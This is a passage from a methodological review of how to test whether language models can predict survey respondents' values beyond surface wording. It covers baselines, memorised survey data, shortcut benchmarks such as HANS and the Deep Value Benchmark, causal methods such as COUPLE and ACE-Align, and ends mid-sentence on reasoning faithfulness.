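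If the aim is to predict whole groups, a suitable baseline is to ask the model about the population directly. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had models play up to 500 people and tick all the options that applied to them. The resulting totals were off by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Asking the same models what share of the population would tick each option reduced the average error to 6.3 points and was more accurate in all nine comparisons. When the simulated people gave probabilities instead of ticks, the error fell to 5.3 points. Even so, a close match with published totals is weak evidence that a model can simulate individuals, because it can produce similar totals without simulating anybody.

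### Baselines for a hidden category

Suppose a tester hides every question about religion. If the model lacks only one person's religious answers, as in ExpertIVS, the tester can still build every baseline from other people's answers. If the tester removes everyone's religious answers from training, the baselines that use the most common answer, a regression or similar respondents all need data that the model never received.

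The tester still has those answers and can calculate the three scores as reference points. A model that scores below them may have inferred something anyway, since it had less information. But if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer in each country, its accuracy alone gives no reason to think it can distinguish between people in the same country.

A fair comparison uses the four baselines that need no answers from the hidden category. The two based on wording are the most important for testing cross-value generalisation, because they rely directly on surface matching. DVMap's results include neither.

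Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, compared GPT-4.1 with a baseline that used question wording. They gave the model the profiles of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents, along with each person's answers to 258 questions from a 2025 survey, and had it answer 22 questions planned for 2026. They then ranked the 22 questions by the model's average answers, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking from real respondents. The baseline, which copied the average from the 2025 question with the most similar wording, had a correlation of only 0.22.

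This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 did more than copy from the nearest question, although the baseline was weak. The baseline matched questions by shared words without aligning their answer scales, and it paired questions about walking and cycling with one about attending religious services. It also ranked questions by how much people's answers varied better than GPT-4.1 did (0.43 against 0.31).

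One of the 22 questions, whether people had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, was also in the 2025 data. The model copied each simulated resident's 2025 answer to it, which gave a prediction of 64%. The real figure in 2026 was 37.5%.

### Why the number of categories matters

Adding respondents could not make up for DVMap's small number of test items, and it cannot make up for a small number of held-out categories either. A simple formula shows how little adding respondents helps.

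Let k be the number of held-out categories and n the number of people tested on each. Let B be the standard deviation of the true gain between categories and W that of the gain between people within one. The standard error of the average gain is roughly

√(B²/k + W²/(k × n))

Increasing n shrinks only the second term. Suppose B is 8 percentage points, and testing 1,000 people per category gives each category's gain a standard error of 2 points. With six categories, the average gain has a standard error of 3.4 points. Testing 100,000 people per category reduces it only to 3.3 points, while testing twelve categories with 1,000 people each reduces it to 2.4.

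Rotating the held-out category makes the most of a single survey. In Wang and colleagues' test of ExpertIVS, which did this with 13 headings, summaries beat the plain list of statements every time, by between 2.4 points (security, social values) and 8.7 points (religious values). The average of the 13 gains is 5.2 points and their standard deviation is 2.3. The 95% interval over categories is

5.2 ± 2.18 × 2.3 / √13 = 5.2 ± 1.4

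or 3.8 to 6.6 points. The multiplier 2.18 comes from the t distribution for 13 values. The advantage of summaries therefore seems to hold across the survey's themes. A tester who had hidden only security, social values and social capital would have found an average gain of 2.5 points, and one who had hidden only religion, corruption and migration would have found 8.1.

The same calculation works for the difference between a model and a baseline. Ku and colleagues report accuracy for 13 political themes, though they did not hold the themes out. On average, the language models scored 8.2 points below the random forest, with an interval of 3.3 to 13.1 points. The average gap falls to 6.1 points without the theme of Taiwan's independence or unification with China.

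These intervals are approximate and probably too narrow. Any two of the 13 rotations share 11 visible headings, so their results are not independent. If some headings overlap in content, such as religious values and ethical norms, there are effectively fewer than 13 headings. The headings are also not a random sample of all human values.

Many studies calculate their intervals over people or answers instead of questions. Chen and colleagues did this for their 16 questions, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Bafna and colleagues resampled their 22 questions and got an interval of 0.34 to 0.90 for their correlation of 0.71. More respondents would hardly have narrowed it, because two random halves of the real respondents already ranked the questions almost identically (a correlation of 0.98).

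### Survey results the model may have memorised

Removing a category from a model's fine-tuning data does not remove it from its pretraining text. According to Zhao and colleagues, anyone can download the World Values Survey's individual answers as a spreadsheet with a codebook. Catalogue pages also list the national counts for each question.

A model could have memorised the wording of questions, the totals, or the answers of individual people. Totals are probably the main concern for prediction tests, because they appear as readable text in many places. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) raises this problem for its own predictions of votes in Germany's 2017 election, since models may have memorised the result and used it instead of the voter's profile. In a cross-value test, training might teach a model to give the most common answer in the person's country. The model could then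 do the same for a held-out category by recalling published totals, and so beat its untrained version without inferring one value from another.

One way to look for memorisation is to ask a model to reproduce a questionnaire's text. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, hid a key word in each item of four well-known psychological questionnaires, including one based on Schwartz's values. GPT-5 filled in 79% of the words correctly, and the average for 21 models was 39%. The models also matched items almost perfectly to the traits they measure, but this is weaker evidence of memorisation because a careful reader could often do the same. When given only an item's number, the models produced text that was, on average, no closer to the original item than a general definition of the trait.

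These findings mainly affect tests of a model's own stated values, because a model that recognises a questionnaire can aim for a particular score. On average, GPT-5 came within 0.1 points of a requested score. A model can know the questions without knowing how people in Egypt answered them.

Less familiar questionnaires produce less recall. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether 37 models could recite three questionnaires in Lithuanian translation. The highest rate of close reproduction was 4.7% of the items, and 22 models reproduced none. But a model may have memorised text that it fails to recite. *The Memorization Problem* (2025), which found that GPT-4o could recall exact economic figures, notes that a different prompt may bring out what the first one did not. Doudkin's models refused to recite survey tables, but he could not rule out that they had used remembered figures and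 adjusted them.

A second method compares a model's accuracy on data from before and after its training text ends. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) applied it to models that guess voters' race from their names, using North Carolina's public voter file. Claude Haiku guessed correctly for 82.6% of earlier voters and 81.5% of the 675 who registered after its training data ended. The result rules out a drop of more than five points, so the model was probably not relying much on memorised records. With a much smaller sample, the test could have missed a substantial drop, and *The Memorization Problem* describes this as a general weakness of such comparisons.

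The most convincing protection against a model already knowing the answers is to make predictions before the answers exist. Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions in July 2026, before the new survey of 1,161 residents began. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model might have known older answers to them. On the other 12, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.80.

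A new wave of an existing survey gives much less protection against memorisation if it repeats the old questions. Among 44 questions that appeared in both Baltimore surveys, the 2025 averages predicted the 2026 ranking with a correlation of 0.98, so a model that had memorised the old results would do extremely well on the new ones. Testers therefore need new questions as well as new respondents.

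Models can also be tested on unpublished breakdowns of old data. Doudkin calculated the answers of three narrow demographic groups that had no published table. The national figures were off by 7.0 points on average for these groups, and neither the simulated people nor asking the model directly did better. The good match with published totals did not carry over, though three groups are too few for a firm conclusion.

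A tester who has only old, published data can still check how well the model distinguishes people within one country. A memorised national total is the same for everybody there, so it can't help the model tell them apart. Memorised breakdowns by age or education could help a little, and a regression on demographics shows how much.

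## How can a test separate values from surface features?

A model that beats a wording-based baseline may still rely partly on wording. A more direct test starts with examples in which a value and a surface feature both predict the right answer, then uses test cases in which they predict different answers. The model's choice in those cases shows which of the two it followed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple case that doesn't involve language. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. No one could have determined from its success in training whether it had learned to find coins or to go to that spot.

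### Shortcuts in language inference

Researchers have used this method in natural language inference, the task of predicting whether one sentence implies a second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predicted implication whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, so training did little to correct models that used it.

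McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which a shortcut based on surface features gives the right answer for half of the 30,000 sentence pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models that did well on the ordinary test were almost always right on the first half. On the second half, most of their scores were below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced the problem, so the failure was at least partly due to the original training data.

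Another check is a partial-input baseline, which hides a part of the question that a model should need. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. The classifier did far better than always giving the most common answer, because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues in their choice of words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) recommended this check after applying it to ten datasets. The check is still useful now that models write many test items, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in model-written sentences.

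Testers can also make small edits to an item, some of which change the right answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls such a group of related items a contrast set and gives a model credit only if it gets every item in the set right.

HANS tested models that had already been trained on ordinary data. Later researchers also controlled the examples the models learned from. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues put 16 ambiguous examples in a prompt. In one task, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones about restaurants. When the test included positive restaurant reviews, two versions of GPT-3 strongly favoured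 sentiment over topic. On language inference, however, the original version tended to follow surface features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to follow meaning. Whether a model prefers the surface feature therefore depends on the model and on the two features.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to values. It tests how a model predicts a user's choices, not how the model itself behaves.

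In one example, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI legal assistants and prefers the one that avoids harm and sends regular updates. The other corrects past errors and reports only when necessary. The test then swaps the styles, so the assistant that avoids harm reports only when necessary and the one that corrects errors sends regular updates. If the model predicts that the user will choose the assistant that avoids harm, it has followed the value, while predicting the other choice means it has followed the style.

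The benchmark has eleven values. Six are moral duties adapted from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and fairness, and five come from Schwartz's list, including tradition and universalism. It also has 20 pairs of opposite styles, such as formal and informal address. GPT-4o suggested candidate styles, and the researchers chose among them using crowdworkers' ratings of how shallow, neutral and widely applicable they were.

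Ashkinaze and colleagues made 400 combinations of values, styles and settings such as healthcare or finance. They tested each combination with 5 (listed as 4 in the results), 20 and 40 past choices, asking the model ten questions at each number, each in its own prompt. This made 12,000 prompts per model, and nine models gave 104,725 usable answers.

The researchers also ran three checks with people:

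- 28 people rated pairs of values and pairs of styles as deep or shallow. For the styles that made the final selection and the values, 91% of the ratings that took a side were on the expected one.
- 20 people learned which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice. They picked the matching option in 91% of 200 trials.
- 21 people matched options to the values and styles they were meant to express, and were right in 98% of 210 trials.

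So people can recognise the values in the text. But no people took the main test, which requires working out a user's value from past choices. Without a human score, we can't tell how far the models fall short of people.

The models followed the value in only 30% of cases, and all nine were below 50%. The table gives the percentage for each model, along with results for two other prompts that Ashkinaze and colleagues tried on a sample of 1,302 questions:

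| Model | Standard prompt | With written reasoning | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
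| All models | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, but not consistently. The smaller Llama beat the larger one by 13 points, while the larger Gemini beat the smaller one by six. The value made more difference than the setting. Models followed tradition in 51% of cases and universalism in 42%, and did worst on honesty and self-improvement. They tended to do better on values they rated as distinctive and less widely held, though this analysis was exploratory.

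Asking the models to write out their reasoning lowered the score to 25%. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that this drew more attention to the styles, which the models often mentioned in their explanations. But they asked for only about 50 words of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason at length before they answer. The newest models in the test date from April 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on later ones, so the 30% figure may not hold for current models.

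### Is following the style a mistake?

The examples fit both explanations equally well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes this precise:

odds of value over style after the examples = odds before × P(choices | value) / P(choices | style)

Both explanations predict every past choice, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same however many examples there are. The models indeed scored almost the same with the fewest examples (31%) as with the most (30%). The benchmark therefore mainly measures which explanation a model treats as more likely before it sees any examples. Treating the surface feature as more likely may not be wrong, since someone who has chosen frequent updates 40 times may simply like frequent updates.

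Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. They suggest using the score to compare models or track changes over time, without expecting it to reach 100%. They also point out that the models scored only 33% even when the prompt told them to follow the user's underlying values over shallow preferences when the two conflicted.

This is a good reply, because the instruction makes the goal clear. But the model still has to work out which feature is the value, which isn't always obvious from the items. In one of the legal examples, an option describes regular updates as "transparency" that may help prevent problems, and many people would call transparency a value. The crowdworkers who judged the styles to be shallow had rated short definitions, not these longer descriptions.

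The styles may also have been easier to spot than the values. The prompt for writing the items banned the names of the values but not those of the styles. One style's definition mentions feedback "only when necessary", and an option in the test offers feedback "only when absolutely necessary". When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which value a user preferred, the models chose the matching option 95% of the time, so the researchers conclude that the models' difficulty is in inferring the value from past choices. That is plausible, but a more noticeable style could produce the same results. A tester could check this by making the value and the style equally prominent and seeing whether the score changes.

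Another objection is that values and styles rarely coincide perfectly in real life. Ashkinaze and colleagues reply that they deliberately tested a worst case, because the result would be harder to interpret if the two coincided only partly. Real preference data do mix values with surface features. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that reward models, which score answers during training, often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues warn that people's preferences between answers reflect qualities such as fluency as well as values, and that people with different priorities can arrive at similar answers.

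Partial overlap would test inference better, though. If value and style coincided in 90% of a user's choices, 40 examples would include about four in which they conflicted. Suppose a model starts by giving the value explanation a 30% chance, and whichever explanation is true predicts nine in ten of the conflicting choices. One choice in favour of the value should raise that chance to 79%, and a second should raise it to 97%, so a model that still followed the style would be making a clear mistake.

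Si and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their GPT-3 models. They added examples that fitted only the feature the model was supposed to use. When this was the alternative feature, such as topic or length, the instruction-trained version's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 51.6%, which is still only about the level of chance. Explaining in each example which feature was relevant worked better, raising accuracy to 64.3%.

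Models don't always learn the shortcut, even when it overlaps perfectly with the rule in training. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on abstract-rule tasks in which particular symbols always played the same role, then reversed the roles in the test. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed, but those with a larger vocabulary still applied the rule. More varied wording in the training data might likewise help a model learn values, although nobody has shown this for survey items.

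### Crossing wording with values

A tester can vary the wording of items in held-out categories independently of their value logic, which is whether people who agree with one item tend to agree or disagree with another.

Suppose a model trains on religion but not on family. One training item is "It is important to follow the customs handed down by one's religion". The tester writes four family items and tells the model that a person agreed with the religion item. The expected answers are then:

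| Family item | Wording | Value logic | Surface matching predicts | Inference predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is important to follow the rules handed down by one's parents" | Similar | Same | Agree | Agree |
| "It is important to question the rules handed down by one's parents" | Similar | Opposite | Agree | Disagree |
| "Adult children should get their father's blessing before they marry" | Different | Same | No match, so the usual answer | Agree |
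| "Couples can raise a family perfectly well without marrying" | Different | Opposite | No match, so the usual answer | Disagree |

The first item cannot distinguish a model that infers unseen values from one that matches words. DVMap's item on the courts was like the first item, while its item on trust in strangers was closer to the second.

A model may use both wording and values, and the four items make it possible to measure each. For every item, the tester compares people who agreed with the religion item with similar people from the same country who disagreed. The effect is the difference in how often the model predicts "agree" for the two groups. This removes the item's usual answer, which is the same for both. If the influences of wording and values simply add up, then:

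effect = s × (1 for similar wording, 0 for different) + v × (1 for the same logic, −1 for opposite)

Here s is the influence of surface matching and v is the influence of inference. If the effects on the four items were +50, +10, +20 and −20 percentage points, they would fit s = 30 and v = 20. The model would have the wrong sign on the second item, but it would still have learned something about how religious and family values are related. If the last two effects were both zero, there would be no evidence of inference beyond similar wording.

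Scoring the four items as a contrast set is stricter, because a model passes only if it gets all four right. A model that guesses at random between "agree" and "disagree" passes one time in 16, and one that relies only on surface matching never passes, because it always gets the second item wrong.

The expected answers must come from people, not from the tester's idea of what a religious person believes. A sample of respondents should answer all five questions, and the tester should keep only the questions whose correlations have the expected sign in each country. The correlations should also be about equally strong for questions with similar wording and questions with different wording. Otherwise a weak effect on the marriage questions might only mean that people's views on marriage are less closely tied to religion.

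Testing equal numbers of people who accept and reject the religion item also helps. A predictor that sees only the family item then can't beat chance, so clues in the family item's wording are not enough. The tester needs many such sets, from several held-out categories.

### Changing the wording without changing the question

An easier method is to reword existing items. But survey respondents answered the original wording, so if the new version means something slightly different, a changed prediction may be correct. Models can also react to text that should make no difference. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added emotional but irrelevant material to moral questions, which shifted models' judgments by 30% or more in some cases.

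**Keyword removal** tests whether a model depends on a particular word. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) gave 14 models unfinished sentences with and without the word "morally" at the end. They also examined features (patterns in a model's internal activity) that had seemed to detect moral content. These features responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the sentence was about.

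Removing a word can also change a question's meaning. Without "duty", the item on having children might become "It is good for society to have children", which someone could accept while rejecting any duty to have them. To guard against such problems, Liga and colleagues had five people rate 242 pairs of phrases without knowing the intended categories. They kept the 227 pairs for which the ratings matched the intended meaning closely enough.

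**Paraphrase** changes more of the words. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers to original and paraphrased political questionnaires correlated at 0.92 or more in each of three languages. But individual results could still change a lot. A 2.1-point difference between GPT-3.5's economic positions in two languages disappeared with the paraphrased version. Overall agreement therefore doesn't show that a single item is stable.

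Small changes in emphasis can also matter. "How important is God in your life?" is a different question from "How religious are you?" In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), models answered a question about God much more consistently after the researchers restored the survey's original wording. The best check is to ask people both versions and see whether their answers are similar.

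A model can also pass a paraphrase test without generalising to a new value. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 25 rewordings of each opinion question, with answers typical of one group or another. The models' answers shifted toward the favoured group's on the original questions and, to a lesser extent, on questions left out of training.

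**Negating** a statement should reverse the model's answer. This also tests whether the model tends to agree with everything. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared items such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". Across five personality traits, scores on the two kinds of item were negatively correlated among 20,993 people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated among 56 models (0.61 to 0.81).

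The two kinds of item make it possible to separate content from a general tendency to agree:

content = (original − reversed) / 2

agreement bias = (original + reversed) / 2 − midpoint of the scale

On a five-point scale, a model that answers 4 to both versions has a content score of 0 and an agreement bias of +1. A model that answers 4 and then 2 has a content score of +1 and no bias. Meyer and colleagues studied models' descriptions of themselves, but a similar bias could affect predictions about other people. Models can also be biased toward disagreeing. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), some models mostly said "no" both when asked if using a tool was wise and when asked if it was unwise.

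However, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "yes" to a negative question may mean either agreement or disagreement. Full statements with an agree–disagree scale avoid some of this confusion. The tester must also choose the right opposite of each statement. Rejecting a duty to have children is different from believing in a duty not to have them, and many people would reject both.

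**Translation** removes nearly all the shared words, but a multilingual model could still match topics across languages. Translation may also change what a question means. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) measured how well a model reproduced differences between Saudi and American values. Translating the survey items into Arabic lowered the score by 29.5 points, while translating the description of the person lowered it by only 3.9. The study used only one translation, so the cause could be Arabic itself or the choice of words.

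The effect can also differ between models. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), three models strongly favoured the English stereotype that an elderly woman needs help with a smartphone. Of these, Aya-23 kept this preference in Chinese but reversed it in Spanish, while Qwen kept it in Spanish but reversed it in Swahili.

Automatic similarity scores are a weak safeguard against bad translations. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), the set of translations that scored as more similar to the originals (0.79 against 0.71) changed models' answers more. Two native Chinese speakers also checked a sample and found that it kept the original meaning. A tester could also compare several independent translations, each with a paraphrase in the same language. If a prediction changes as much between two Arabic versions as between Arabic and English, the language is probably not the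 cause.

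## What would show that a model follows a causal chain?

Rewording and translating items can rule out surface matching, but a model that passes those tests may still rely on a correlation. Before we can say that it follows a causal chain, we need evidence for three claims:

1. The model predicts a held-out value better than suitable baselines do.
2. It uses another value to do so. If a tester changes that value and nothing else, the prediction changes.
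3. It represents how one value brings about the other, so it also predicts correctly what happens when something interferes with the link.

Accuracy on held-out items supports only the first claim. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with human data from twenty sources and found that the models often altered the relationships between traits. Doing well on one kind of test did not mean a model would do well on the others.

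### A chain and its rival

Take this chain, with invented numbers:

puts the environment first → sees parenthood as a private matter → rejects a duty to have children

The view of parenthood is the mediator, the variable through which the first view affects the last. Suppose half of the population puts the environment first. Of these people, 70% see parenthood as private, compared with 30% of those who put growth first. Among people who see it as private, 80% reject the duty, compared with 30% of everybody else. The share who reject the duty is then

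environment first: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%

growth first: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 45%

An intervention sets a variable regardless of what would normally determine it. If a lottery decided who puts the environment first, the chain would again produce 65% and 45%. If a second intervention made everyone see parenthood as private, 80% of both groups would reject the duty, because the environmental view affects the answer only through how people see parenthood.

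Now reverse the first arrow:

puts the environment first ← sees parenthood as a private matter → rejects a duty to have children

The view of parenthood is now a common cause of the other two. With suitable numbers, every combination of the three answers is exactly as frequent as before, so a survey can't distinguish the two diagrams. The lottery could distinguish them, because both groups would now reject the duty at the same rate, 55%.

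A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Take a woman who puts the environment first, sees parenthood as private and rejects the duty. Would she have rejected it if she had put growth first? We infer what we can about her from her actual answers, change her stance, and predict the rest. If the first diagram is right and each person has a fixed inclination toward each view, 3 in 7 people like her would still see parenthood as private and still reject the duty. The other 4 in 7 would no longer see parenthood as private, but 3 in 8 of them would reject the duty anyway. The chance that she would have rejected it is therefore about 64%, compared with 45% for a random person whom the lottery assigned to growth.

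Nobody can check the 64% by asking her, because we observe only the answer she gave. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the same problem for people who choose between two model responses. A tester can run both versions of the prompt on a language model, but the result is evidence about the model, not about the woman.

To test the third claim, the tester can vary how the person came to hold the view. In one prompt, she puts the environment first, and in another, a lottery sent her to a course that persuaded her of the view. Real experiments can supply the correct answers. In Coppock and Green's experiments, persuading people on one policy left their opinions in other areas almost unchanged. A model that had learned only the correlations would wrongly predict that those opinions would change too.

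### COUPLE: changing the values behind a response

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) turns the steps of counterfactual reasoning into a method called COUPLE. The method controls which values a model expresses in its own writing and does not predict respondents' answers. The user gives the model a value objective, such as 5 out of 5 for self-direction and 4 for hedonism, and the model's response should reflect those priorities.

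COUPLE uses a structural causal model, which lists the variables and gives a function for how each depends on others:

concepts = F₁(values, relations between values, question, ε₁)

response = F₂(concepts, question, ε₂)

The concepts are short phrases that express a value in context, such as "express personal identity freely". They are the mediator between the values and the response. The ε terms stand for everything else, including tone and style.

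Suppose a model has defended school uniforms because they preserve tradition. COUPLE then works as follows:

1. A language model infers the values behind this response (tradition 5, self-direction 1) and extracts the concepts. The remaining text stands in for ε₂.
2. COUPLE replaces the inferred scores with the user's.
3. The language model writes a new concept for each value and then a new response, which argues for letting students choose their own clothes.

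Both functions are prompts to a language model. Guo and colleagues specified in the prompts how the values should interact, rather than estimating the functions from data. For example, they instruct the model to express the target value less strongly if an opposing value has a high score.

The tests of COUPLE used 396 opinion questions from the Touché23-ValueEval dataset, with 15 value profiles from human surveys, and moral dilemmas from DailyDilemma. The table compares COUPLE with the best other prompting method in each case. The error measures the gap between the requested and expressed scores, and the correlation measures whether the priorities are in the right order.

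| Test | Error, best other method | Error, COUPLE | Correlation, best other method | Correlation, COUPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touché, GPT-4.1 mini | 1.98 | 1.43 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Touché, DeepSeek-R1 | 1.72 | 1.08 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| DailyDilemma, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| DailyDilemma, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

(The Touché errors are hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues define the error as an average over values, which can't exceed 4 on a five-point scale, but one of their detailed results is 5.49. The figures may be sums.)

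GPT-4o mini scored the responses with the same rubric that COUPLE uses to infer values, which may have favoured COUPLE. But human judges also preferred it. In 200 comparisons with a plain value prompt, they rated COUPLE's response closer to the target 64% of the time and further away 10% of the time.

COUPLE is good at expressing the values a user asks for. The "unseen value objectives" that Guo and colleagues say it also works for are new combinations of scores on familiar values. The prompt names each relevant value and its score, so the model doesn't have to infer any of them. To test cross-value generalisation, a tester could specify self-direction and hedonism, leave out tradition, and compare how much the responses favour tradition with how much people who have those priorities do.

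The evidence for the causal part is mixed. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote its response from the causal model without starting from the original response, the error rose only from 1.43 to 1.55, and the correlation did not fall. DeepSeek-R1's error rose more, from 1.08 to 1.42. Deleting achievement-related concepts lowered the responses' achievement score from 4.18 to 3.36, against a target of 4. This deletion is a real intervention on a mediator and shows that the concepts affect the response, which is expected when the model writes the response from them.

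In another check, Guo and colleagues randomly marked unrelated values as important in 100 cases. The error barely changed (1.28 to 1.33), which they take as support for the causal structure. But a model that ignored unrelated values would produce the same result even if it didn't understand how the relevant ones interact.

### ACE-Align: comparing the model's shifts with people's

COUPLE has no human answer to compare its counterfactual responses with. Luo and colleagues built such a comparison into the training of ACE-Align, which predicts how groups of people answer surveys. For each answer option, they define the effect of a trait as

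effect = P(option | trait present, rest the same) − P(option | trait absent, rest the same)

They calculate this effect once from the model's probabilities and once from survey responses, then compare the running totals along the answer scale. Suppose that among people, a college education lowers the share who agree with a statement by 10 points, leaves the neutral share unchanged and raises the share who disagree by 10 points. In the model, the changes are −30, +10 and +20. The running totals are −10, −10 and 0 for people and −30, −20 and 0 for the model. The average gap is (20 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 10 points, and training reduces it. A second training term, the anchor, rewards the most common answer in each group, because a model could get every shift right and still start from the wrong shares of answers.

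Luo and colleagues applied this to sex, education, urban or rural residence, and marital status in 14 countries. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the World Values Survey and, for 11 of the countries, tested it on a different survey. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely predicted and real answers match. These are the averages when the prompt specified all four traits:

| Training | Score |
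|---|---|
| None | 80.6 |
| Anchor only | 79.3 |
| Effects only | 82.4 |
| Best competing method | 83.8 |
| Both parts of ACE-Align | 85.4 |

Learning how answers shift with a trait therefore helped, and the anchor helped only when combined with it. The trained model also did well on combinations of traits that Luo and colleagues withheld from training, such as married, college-educated women in cities. This is some evidence that it learned the effects of separate traits instead of memorising whole profiles.

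In ACE-Align's causal graph, the answer depends on the trait and on the context, which includes the country, the question and the other traits. Changing a trait in the prompt is a real intervention on the model. The survey comparison is equivalent to an intervention only if nothing outside the graph influences both the trait and the answer. DVMap's income reversal had no such survey comparison.

ACE-Align looks at how demographic traits affect answers, so it provides no evidence about how one value affects another. But a tester could replace the demographic trait with a stance, then use survey data to compare people who prioritize the environment with those who prioritize economic growth, matched on country, sex, education, residence and marital status. If the model's predictions about children differed between the two stances by the same amount as these people's answers, that would be good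 evidence for the second claim.

### Causal graphs of a model's own values

*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* looks for causal links among the values a model expresses as its own. The study asked two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, questions about 17 values, including achievement, empathy and religion. To vary the answers, it assigned each model 100 invented roles (plus an empty one) and, under each role, amplified 25 features inside the model one at a time. This gave 101 × 25 = 2,525 sets of value scores per model.

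An established method, the Peter-Clark algorithm, then drew the graph. It starts with a link between every pair of values and deletes a link if the two values are statistically independent once other values are held fixed. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. The method assumes no loops and no hidden common causes.

The researchers tested the graphs on new roles and questions. When one value changed, they counted how often the values downstream of it in the graph changed too, and how often the other values did. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph of human values based on Schwartz's theory.

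| Model and method | Own graph: downstream | Own graph: others | GPT-4o's graph: downstream | GPT-4o's graph: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The models' own graphs had some predictive power. In GPT-4o's graph, the supposedly downstream values changed less often than the others in all four cases. The researchers conclude that the models' values have a different structure from people's.

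The comparison doesn't establish that, because nobody measured a causal graph in people. Schwartz's circle doesn't show which values cause which, so GPT-4o had to supply the arrows. The list of values it worked from includes "anxiety disorder" and "breadth of interest", neither of which is among Schwartz's ten values.

The arrows in the models' own graphs are also doubtful. A role changed 14.6 of Gemma's 17 values on average, so the role is a common cause of many changes, and the algorithm assumes there are no such common causes. An internal feature changed only about four values, but that is still not an intervention on a single value. A better test would change one value, confirm that it had changed, and then check whether the others changed in the predicted direction. The percentages in the table count changes in either direction.

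Models resemble people more in studies that measure only which values go together. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) identified a direction in a model's internal activity for each of Schwartz's ten values. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among these directions, and the values fell into clusters consistent with Schwartz's circle. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations in models' values of −0.78 between risk-taking and security and 0.65 between social responsibility and benevolence. A model could reproduce these patterns because the same values go together in human text, even if none of its values influences another.

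### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

If a model writes that a woman rejects the duty to have children because she sees parenthood as private, it seems to have named its own mediator. This is evidence only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached the answer. Reasoning can agree with the answer without being faithful, and sometimes it doesn't even agree. In the study of Gemma and Llama's values, the written reasoning and the answer disagreed in 18% and 15% of cases.

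Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat the reasoning as a mediator between prompt and answer. In their account, faithful reasoning has three properties:

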